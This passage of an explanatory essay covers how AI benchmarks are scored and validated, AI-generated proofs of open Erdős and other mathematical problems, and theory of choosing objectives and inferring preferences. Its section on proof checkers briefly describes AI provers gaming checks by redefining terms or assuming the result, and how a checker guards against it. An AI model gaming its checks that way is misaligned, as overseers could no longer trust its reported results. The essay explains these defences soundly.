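*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a decision an employer might face. It gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often people judged the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

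An all-or-nothing bar can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies from project to project along a normal curve, and a project passes if its quality reaches a fixed bar. A 2.5% pass rate means that the average project is 1.96 standard deviations below the bar, and a 41.3% rate means that it is 0.22 below. An agent exactly halfway between those averages would pass only about 14% of projects. The first half of the improvement in quality would therefore add 11 points to the score and the second half 27. (The real distribution may have another shape, but any bar in the tail of a bell-shaped curve has this effect.)

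Partial credit could reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent completes 90% of the work on every project and finishes none, while another finishes three projects in ten and does 20% of the work on the others. They score 0% and 30% under all-or-nothing scoring, but average 90% and 44% with partial credit. A client who can do the last tenth of the work should hire the first agent, while one who knows nothing about the work and needs a finished product should prefer the second, provided someone can tell which three projects are good. The index's 41.3% doesn't account for the effort of identifying the good projects.

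IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes three tests from the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, each with a different scoring rule. Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, gave partial credit. On a test about spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A legal benchmark gave zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. That rule is reasonable for a document going to court, but it would be strange for a first draft that a lawyer will check line by line.

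A scoring rule also has to specify how to treat missing results. Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard had excluded the nine tasks on which a fallback model took over from Fable. To close the gap, Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest, so the exclusion is unlikely to explain Astra's lead, although it would have mattered more if the scores had been closer.

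### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A sensible scoring rule doesn't help if the questions test the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test qualities, such as personality, that they couldn't check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, breaks construct validity into several kinds of evidence.

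A test has face validity if it looks right, and content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the quality it is meant to measure. Counting mugs looks like an everyday skill, but Humanity's First Exam has no long conversations or tools, so it covers only part of what most people would call reliability. ARC Prize likewise says that its games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

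The other kinds of validity concern correlations. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests that measure the same quality, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of something else. Criterion validity usually means agreement with an outcome outside the test, such as whether clients accept the work. This is often the most valuable evidence for a buyer, and it takes the longest to collect.

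*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains how to check convergence and discrimination with a latent factor model. In its simplest form, each benchmark's standardised score is λF + e, where F is a hidden ability that all the benchmarks share, λ is how strongly the score depends on it, and e is error specific to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their λs. If three mathematics tests each have λ = 0.9, each pair should have a correlation of 0.81, which an analyst can check.

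The calculation can't identify what F is. If the correlations are all 0.81, the shared ability might be mathematical reasoning or familiarity with competition problems, and the equations would fit equally well either way. Adding tests that should separate the two, such as new problems in an unfamiliar style, would help, but someone has to think of the rival explanation first.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long dealt with. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), names four levels: the background concept (the loose everyday idea), the systematised concept (an explicit definition of it), the measurement instrument (the tasks and scoring rule) and the individual measurements. It criticises machine-learning researchers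 for tending to jump from the loose idea straight to the instrument.

Kelly and colleagues included that level. They define reliability as consistently producing correct outputs, not as servers staying online. Because the definition is in writing, a reader can dispute it, which is much harder to do with an undefined word such as "intelligence". A nurse who knows no statistics might object that a reliable assistant should also admit when it doesn't know. Wallach and colleagues want evaluations to leave room for this sort of contribution.

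The same model can do well on one quality and badly on another. Some users quoted by thezvi praised GPT-6.2 Astra for solving mathematical problems that other models had failed to solve. At Every, a company with a team of 30, nobody who tried it switched back to it, and the team called it a step back for writing. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would not have predicted the reaction at Every.

### Designing a test for a benefits office

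Suppose a benefits office is considering an assistant that answers questions about claims. Staff currently answer all of these questions. The table shows each step of the design, working back from the decision to the score, and separates what the office must judge from what it can check by calculation.

| Step | What people must judge | What calculation can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether the choice is to let the assistant answer claimants directly or only draft replies for staff | Nothing yet |
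| Quality to measure | What a good answer is, and whether "please ask a caseworker" counts as one | Whether graders apply the definition consistently |
| Tasks | Which rare but serious problems to include | Whether the sample resembles real enquiries |
| Set-up | Which documents, memory and instructions the assistant will have | How far the score moves when these change |
| Scoring and averaging | How bad each mistake is, and whose results count separately | Each assistant's score under each rule |
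| Pass mark | How many wrong answers are tolerable | Whether the evidence shows that the assistant meets the mark |
| Result that would change the decision | What the office will do after each possible result | How likely the test is to give a clear result |

The office might define a good answer as one that correctly tells claimants what they can get and what to do next, so politeness would earn no marks. The tasks should come mostly from past enquiries, with extra questions about appeal deadlines and other matters where a mistake could cost someone months of income. Claimants will ask the same thing in different words and should all get the right answer, so the families in Humanity's First Exam are a good model. The test should use the same software as claimants, given how much memory alone changed the results on ARC-AGI-3.

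Now suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Referred to a caseworker | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant P | 940 | 10 | 50 |
| Assistant Q | 850 | 140 | 10 |

P's accuracy is nine points higher than Q's. But if a referral takes one unit of staff time and a wrong answer does k units of harm, P's total loss is 10 + 50k and Q's is 140 + 10k, so Q is better whenever k is above 3.25. A wrong answer that makes someone miss a month's rent is surely worse than four short conversations with a caseworker, so Q looks like the better choice. The office has to make that judgement, though, as courts do when they weigh mistakes about defendants.

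The average can also hide poor results for a small group. Q could be right for 88% of the 900 people who ask in English and only 58% of the 100 who ask in another language, which comes to 85% overall. Giving both groups equal weight would lower the score to 73%. If the office thinks 58% is unacceptable whatever the average, it should set a separate minimum for that group.

The office might set the pass mark at 2% wrong answers, perhaps because its own staff make mistakes at about that rate. Q's 10 mistakes in 1,000 questions give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, so Q passes. Two mistakes in 200 is the same rate, but the interval would reach 3.6%, so the office couldn't tell whether Q meets the pass mark. These intervals assume that the questions are unrelated. Asking 250 questions four times each would give less information, because answers to the same question tend to be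 wrong together. For this reason, as Rojas notes, the margins of error for Humanity's First Exam come from resampling whole families.

Before running the test, the office should write down what it will do with the result. It might let the assistant answer directly if the whole interval for its error rate is below 2%, and otherwise have it keep drafting answers for staff. If the true error rate is 1%, a test with 1,000 questions has only about a 70% chance of meeting that condition, and one with 2,000 has about a 95% chance. The office can then decide whether the extra questions are worth the money. If managers would launch the assistant whatever the result, they could skip the test and save its cost, but it would be better to reconsider the launch.

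### The objection from comparability

A serious objection to every office writing its own test is that nobody can then say which model is best, and a supplier can always find a test that flatters its product. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI declared a new era of AI based on a score of 99.9%, the higher of two that ARC Prize had published that day. A common test, fixed in advance by someone who isn't selling anything, makes that kind of selection easier to spot.

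A common test makes models comparable only on what it measures. Ranking P above Q on accuracy is fair, but it would lead this office to choose the wrong assistant. The office can use a standard benchmark to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it with its own test. It can give every supplier the same questions, set-up and scoring rule in that test, so that they are compared fairly on what the office needs.

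Publishing detailed results lets readers apply a different scoring rule without running the models again. *EarthRecord*'s counts, for example, are enough to calculate three different scores. The office could make this possible for P and Q by publishing the question type, language and outcome of every attempt, while keeping the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Another office that considers referrals more expensive could then use its own costs. It still wouldn't know how the models perform on anything the first office didn't test, such as answers given over the telephone. A ministry comparing 40 offices would need one shared test, with a scoring rule chosen for the ministry's decision.

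## AI and open mathematical problems: correct proofs and their worth

In 2026, AI systems proved hundreds of results that mathematicians had left open, and computers checked every step of many of the proofs. Such a check establishes that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches what the person who posed the problem meant, or that the problem was worth solving.

### What a proof checker settles

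Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics. A Lean file contains a formal statement, such as "there are infinitely many primes", and a proof. The proof is detailed enough for a small program, the kernel, to check that every step follows from the rules. A writer can fill a gap in the proof with the word "sorry", which the kernel treats as an unproved assumption.

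An AI system that only needs an accepted proof might try to cheat, as coding agents do with tests. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures from the problem lists of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and guarded against cheating with a program called Comparator, which kept a trusted copy of each conjecture. Comparator accepted a proof only if it established exactly that conjecture or its negation, using the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. An agent therefore couldn't redefine "prime" to make a theorem easy, or assume the result it was supposed to prove.

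A bug in Lean's kernel could make it accept an invalid proof, and Lean's developers have had to fix at least one such bug. Even so, a Lean proof is far stronger evidence than passing software tests, because a proof can cover all whole numbers, while tests check only some of them.

### When the formal statement misses the point

Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts the faults by type.

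| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in Lean's grammar | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Misunderstanding of Lean's definitions | 103 | Requiring the zeros beyond a polynomial's highest power to be odd |
| Mistranslation of the source | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the source contains |
| Convention the source left unstated | 23 | "For every N" where the source meant "for every large enough N" |
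| Error in repeating the problem | 15 | An exact number of colours where the original paper set a maximum |
| Mathematical error in the source | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

The definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients could have done a lot of damage. It required every coefficient to be odd. But in Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its highest power are zero, which is even. No polynomial fits the definition, so any claim about all polynomials that fit it is true. Lean's kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of any such claim, however deep it seems.

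Translation into Lean introduced 252 of the 291 mistakes, and the other 39 came from the original texts. These counts include only the mistakes that someone found. To estimate how common mistakes are, the maintainers audited 100 statements from an early version and found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven of these differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. An unfaithful statement is therefore more likely to hinder a prover than to give it an easy win. However, the audit covered solved problems and simple supporting facts, and the rate may be different for open problems, which have no known proof that could expose a mistake.

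AI systems also help to find faults in how problems are stated. When Google's AlphaProof quickly proves or disproves something that ought to be hard, a person rechecks the statement and usually finds a mistake in it. Dantzig found a gap in his diet problem in much the same way, when the solution included 500 gallons of vinegar.

Writing the formal statement before anyone has a solution also helps. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used the statement already in the collection, with only technical changes. The proof shows that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the problem, lists four alternatives in its official version, and OpenAI's result establishes two of them. By itself, the result doesn't show what happens without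 an outside force. The formal statement was faithful to the official one, but a reader who hears only that the problem is solved may not realise that the official wording accepts a proof that includes an outside force.

Versions of a problem that look equivalent can also differ greatly in difficulty. Vaught's conjecture concerns how many different countable structures can satisfy a given set of axioms. One version only rules out an infinite number larger than the number of whole numbers and smaller than the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms, is that no such number exists, so it immediately implies this version of the conjecture. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, excluded this version for that reason.

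### Erdős problem 728

Problem 728 asks how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. For example, a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10 satisfy the condition, because 10! × 2! is exactly 12 times 7! × 5!. In this case, a + b exceeds n by 2.

Erdős had already studied a stricter condition, that a! × b! divides n! alone, and proved that the gap then can't exceed a fixed multiple of log n. The new question was whether the extra factor allows larger gaps. As listed, the problem asked whether the gap could exceed C log n for any constant C, with a and b both larger than εn, where ε is a positive constant. But if ε is below 1, a = b = n meets these requirements, because both sides of the condition are then n! × n! and the gap is n, which exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. Someone had to exclude such answers to make the problem interesting,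 for instance by also requiring a and b to stay below (1 − ε)n.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how AI systems solved the problem. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had translated it into Lean. Participants in an online forum about Erdős's problems considered this only a partial result, because Erdős might well have meant something harder, and they agreed on how to state the problem. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could extend its argument to that version, and two days after his announcement Aristotle produced the proof. It shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many solutions with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, and with a and b both between εn and (1 − ε)n for any ε below one half.

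The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the gap. The condition is then that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. In the example above, m is 5 and k is 2, and 21 divides 252. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides the second number equals the number of carries in adding m to itself in base p. In base 2, 101 + 101 has two carries, and 252 is divisible by 2 twice. The proof shows that, for large M, some m between M and 2M produces enough carries for every prime at once.

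Lean's kernel accepted both of Barreto's proofs. Forum participants, including the mathematician Terence Tao, had to work out which proof answered the question.

### Seven hundred problems at once

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a system called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in checker marked 212 of them as possibly correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports mathematicians' verdicts on the 200 answers they could judge definitively.

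| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but missed the intended question | 50 |
| Correct, but someone had already published a solution | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) therefore did not address the intended problem. Usually this was because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had given Aletheia the conventions used on Bloom's site. Sometimes the source misstated the problem. Problem 75 asks for an infinite network of points that needs uncountably many colours if joined points must have different colours. Erdős described it correctly in two papers but left out a limit on the number of points in a third paper, and the website copied that version. Aletheia correctly solved a fairly difficult problem that Erdős had not meant to pose, and the team discovered this only by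 consulting outside experts.

Checking whether an answer was new took even more work than checking whether it was right. The team at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as earlier solutions were found. The answer to problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. On Bloom's site, "open" has meant roughly that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

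In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found ten published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Finding an existing solution is useful, but it is a different achievement from producing a new one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading Aletheia's 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since most of the 13 solutions were already in the literature.

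Feng and colleagues judged the four new results modest. None would make a research paper on its own, and some were at the level of student exercises. They concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". The best of the four, the solution to problem 1051, later led to a paper in which mathematicians and AI systems proved something more general. Five mathematicians graded the original solution, and one rejected it because Aletheia had called an important step "standard" without proving it. They still disagreed after discussing it. The case shows why formal proofs are useful, since Lean would have required someone to write the step out.

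### Problems that specialists wanted solved

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The problem was well known, so obscurity does not explain the result. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has nearly 2n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does very much better, so that for any δ above zero, the largest possible count is below n^(1+δ) once n is big enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed δ above zero, the largest possible count is at least n^(1+δ) for arbitrarily large values of n.

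Mathematicians had written many papers about the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove it, was impressed, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. In this case the answer alone was news to specialists, because it showed that points can lie in patterns Erdős had thought impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom call this and two other AI solutions a "watershed moment". When OpenAI announced ten more results in August, Bloom rated them even higher.

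*FrontierMath Erdős* is an attempt to choose such problems in advance. The cash prizes Erdős offered for some of his problems were one possible guide, but the amount reflected how important or how difficult he thought a problem was, and a single sum can't separate the two. A hard puzzle with no consequences might carry the same prize as an easier question with many, and AI can make a problem easy without making it more important.

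Bloom instead chose problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and would interest many people in the field. He included some problems with no prize and left out some with large prizes. He admits that the selection is "very personal and subjective" and leans towards his favourite topics. For example, seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Another specialist would have made a different list, though perhaps with much overlap.

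Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra settled three more, including one that Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same total. For n = 4, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős thought the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes, if n is large enough.

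The proof doesn't show how large n has to be, though Bloom thinks somebody could probably work this out from the proof with a little more effort. While trying to understand the argument, he also recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. A mathematician who wanted only the answer to Erdős's question wouldn't need either improvement.

Bloom expected that a solution to any of the chosen problems would very probably contain important new ideas. It is too early to tell whether he was right. Astra's argument for problem 74, which is about colouring infinite networks, is elementary, and the model found a proof in all six of its attempts, once for $47. An elementary proof can still be original, and on a first look the six attempts seemed to contain three distinct arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem can be solved by a small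 change to existing methods that everybody had missed, and that experts may need time to distinguish such a change from a new idea.

The success criterion also excludes some valuable work, because a model gets credit only for proving or disproving the conjecture. It gets none for showing that the conjecture would settle a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians often regard such a result as a conclusive explanation of why a question is hard.

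### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces the text. The medallists argue that AI companies use mathematical problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians treat solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

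The medallists explain why solved problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had found a new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing the solution, simplifying it and connecting it with earlier work, until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems to develop their skills, often caring less about the answer. If AI systems produce answers without this process, the number of solved problems can rise while people's understanding does not. The medallists also warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster "could destroy fertile ground", and they object to rushed announcements that explain results poorly and give too little credit to earlier work.

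This is a plausible case of Goodhart's law. The link between a solution and an insight depended on how people found solutions, much as the Bank of England's link between money and income had depended on how banks behaved. But the link has not disappeared. The AI proof for problem 728 led to more human understanding after several people had worked on it. The proof started as a Lean file that hardly anyone could read, and Sothanaphan turned it into ordinary mathematics with ChatGPT's help. Within a week of the proof, AI systems had solved problems 729 and 401, and people then noticed that both would also follow from modified versions of the same argument. The mathematician Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work the argument resembles, extended his own method to get a very similar result.

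The warning about fertile ground is harder to assess. A student can learn a great deal from a problem with a known answer, as most textbook exercises have. But when an AI solves an open problem, the student loses the chance to solve it first, which matters for getting a job, and perhaps the motivation to spend two years on it. Those losses would mostly affect people early in their careers, and they could be serious even if every AI proof came with a perfect explanation.

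### Replies to the declaration

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, publicly explained why he had not. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other critical replies.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. They also routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. He thinks formally verified machine proofs would give them more results to build on in the same way, and that having too many proofs to study might even be useful, because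 mathematicians would have to decide what is worth understanding. He adds that a truth can have value whether or not anyone understands it, and that it would itself be a discovery if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines.

Nguyen's argument is strong for theorems used as tools. Someone who uses a theorem as one step in a longer argument needs to know that it is true and exactly what it states, and a faithful Lean proof provides both. His comparison with navigation is weaker. He points out that finding one's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody regrets that satellites now do it. But satellites give sailors the position they wanted, while a certificate that a theorem is true doesn't explain why to a mathematician who wants to know.

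M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but was "completely dissatisfied" with their declaration. He argues that nobody had any reason to expect a corporation to share mathematicians' aims. Universities have also rewarded output for decades by counting papers and citations when they hire, and he finds it strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being good at producing what they reward. He thinks the twenty-five Fields medallists wasted a chance to use their influence to change those incentives. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain limited in other ways.

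The proxy is still flawed even if Doğan's criticism is right. If universities were already rewarding published results too heavily, AI makes the problem more urgent, because results are now much easier to produce. Mathematicians could act on the criticism themselves. Whatever the companies do, a department could give as much credit for explaining an AI proof well as for publishing a new theorem.

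### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

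At first, 127 of the 372 results came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI said it would add more, and a few days later Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Aletheia's 50 misdirected answers are a good reason to check, though a newer model with better instructions may well make fewer such mistakes.

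OpenAI had changed some of its practices since the declaration. It consulted a panel of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the panel's main recommendations were to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced rules for correcting and citing the papers, and promised better explanations and citations in future releases. The company also offered to pay for workshops and conferences to study the results.

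OpenAI supplied the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, and it did not identify the problems the model had failed to solve. A list of failures would show specialists which questions still seem to need a new idea. It would also help them judge the successes, because a proof is more significant in a field where the model solved two problems in a hundred than in one where it solved fifty.

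A company can follow the panel's advice to publish promptly and still address the medallists' complaint about rushed announcements if it presents the result as unfinished. The panel described the release as the start of a process, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced the release by saying "We are entering a new era of discovery now", which sounds more like marketing.

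### Deciding which results to study first

Many of the October papers are over 100 pages long. If one expert needed three months to understand and explain each family of results, all 372 families would take 93 years. Mathematicians therefore have to choose which results to study, and AI can help them choose only if it can judge importance as well as it proves theorems.

Some evidence of a problem's importance is available before anyone solves it. *Formal Conjectures* plans to record when each conjecture was first posed and to let people vote on its difficulty and significance. The date is objective, but a problem can stay open for a long time because it is hard or because everyone forgot it, as happened with many of the problems Aletheia solved. Votes would rate difficulty and significance separately, unlike Erdős's prizes, but famous problems would probably attract most of them.

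Later use is better evidence of a proof's worth, but it takes time to appear and can mislead. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls problem 728 open but minor, and says that known methods were enough to solve it. Within days, its proof turned out to cover two more problems. Counting those uses would overstate 728's importance, because the three problems are so closely related that one theorem settles them all. A new method can matter more than any such count, especially if people apply it in a distant field, but this is hard to foresee before the proof exists.

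AI systems have already ranked the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues use the ranking to convey the scale of the October release, which included results on 90 of these problems. The ranking is useful as a rough guide, but its existence is not evidence that the order is right, and a model could do well by putting the most discussed problems first.

Someone could test such a ranking by asking specialists to compare 200 pairs of less famous problems and say which solution would matter more. If the ranking agreed with them on 120 pairs, or 60% (95% confidence interval about 53% to 67%), it would be better than guessing. If two specialists agreed with each other on only 65% of the pairs, the ranking would be almost as good a guide as a second specialist. The test would show whether AI can reproduce experts' opinions about importance. Whether those opinions were right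 would only become clear later, from what people did with the solutions.

Ranking also starts from problems that somebody has already posed. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that it is often much harder to discover the crucial intermediate statements than to prove them. He describes his research as looking for the most basic situation that mathematicians don't yet understand. A model could solve all 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* without having to look for such a situation, because Erdős and others had already found the questions.

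## Whether the choice of objective can itself be calculated

A program that ranks open mathematical problems by importance needs a formula for importance, much as Stigler needed a formula for the best diet. Perhaps a larger calculation could choose the formula. There is a short argument that calculation alone cannot make this choice, but people have disputed its implications at much greater length.

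### The regress

1. An optimiser ranks options with an objective function.
2. To choose that function by optimisation, someone has to treat the possible functions as options and rank them with a second objective function.
3. The second function has to come from somewhere too. Choosing it by optimisation takes a third function, choosing the third takes a fourth, and so on.
4. The series must go on for ever, return to a function already in it, or stop at a function that no optimisation chose.
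5. Nobody can complete an endless series, and a circle proves little, because many functions rank themselves first. If the test of an objective is how much money it saves, "spend as little as possible" wins.
6. So every objective that people actually use depends at some point on something other than optimisation.

The argument works, but it doesn't show that the last function is arbitrary. Mathematical proofs also start from unproved axioms, and few people conclude from this that arithmetic is arbitrary.

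Despite the regress, judging an objective by a higher aim is useful whenever people agree more about the aim than about the objective. Obermeyer and colleagues compared three training targets partly by how well each found sick patients. People who disagree about whether to predict costs or diagnoses may still agree that a care programme is for the sick, and if they do, the comparison helps them choose.

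### Turning preferences into numbers

A popular place to stop the series is with what people already want. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone with coherent preferences chooses as if maximising the average value of some formula. "Coherent" here means four things:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
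- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which one the person prefers.

Suppose a patient in chronic pain is considering an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Full recovery has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. If she would be indifferent between having the operation and living with the pain when the chance of success was 85%, then life with the pain has a utility of 0.85. She should accept an operation that succeeds 90% of the time and refuse one that succeeds 80% of the time. Another patient, who would be indifferent at 95%, should refuse both.

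A doctor could use the theorem to show the first patient that accepting the 80% operation and refusing the 90% one would be inconsistent. But the theorem gives no reason to consider 85% a wiser figure than 95%. Someone who wanted only for strangers to suffer could also satisfy all four conditions.

People's preferences may not exist before they are measured. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) draws on research by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. The same person can rank two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when putting a price on each. When the rankings conflict, an analyst has to decide which answers count before calculating a utility function.

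### Working back from behaviour

A machine could try to infer what people want by watching what they do, instead of asking them. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain someone's behaviour. But people make mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call how people turn wants into actions the planner, and prove that observing behaviour is not enough to tell the planner and the reward function apart.

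Consider a chess player who often loses her queen. Each row of the table explains every move she makes.

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | With some skill and a few blind spots |
| To lose | So wrongly that she plays exactly like someone trying to win, blind spots included |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit, whatever she wants |
| To make precisely these moves | Perfectly |

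A coach who thinks the player wants to win should teach her to guard her queen, while a coach who thinks she wants to lose should teach her to give it away sooner. Watching more of her games wouldn't show which coach is right, because all four accounts predict the same moves.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, and find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help here. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce the player's moves, and the habit account contains little else, so it is about as short as an account can be. Reversing both her goal and her planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to win or lose.

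The realistic account is probably longer than the habit account, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people are willing to pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture, and their results on simplicity assume a programming language that wasn't designed to favour one account.

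Nobody seriously believes that the player wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by arguing that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake. Observers use these beliefs to interpret her behaviour and could not have learned them from it. Her groans after a defeat can't replace these assumptions, because groaning is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's principle that facts about what is never establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

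A language model presumably absorbs many of these assumptions from text in which people explain one another's mistakes. That could be very useful. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine with a few sound assumptions could infer the rest from data. But the decision to trust the text is a normative assumption too, and people don't all make the same ones. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

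### Combining many people's rankings

Hospitals, courts and chatbots serve many people who disagree with each other. Suppose three people rank three policies. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore can't identify a best policy, because for each policy there is another that most people prefer.

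The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options and at least two people, no procedure for combining rankings, including majority voting, can meet all five conditions in the table. Each procedure in the last column breaks one condition and meets the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains the conditions in detail.

| Condition | What it requires | A procedure that breaks only this one |
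|---|---|---|
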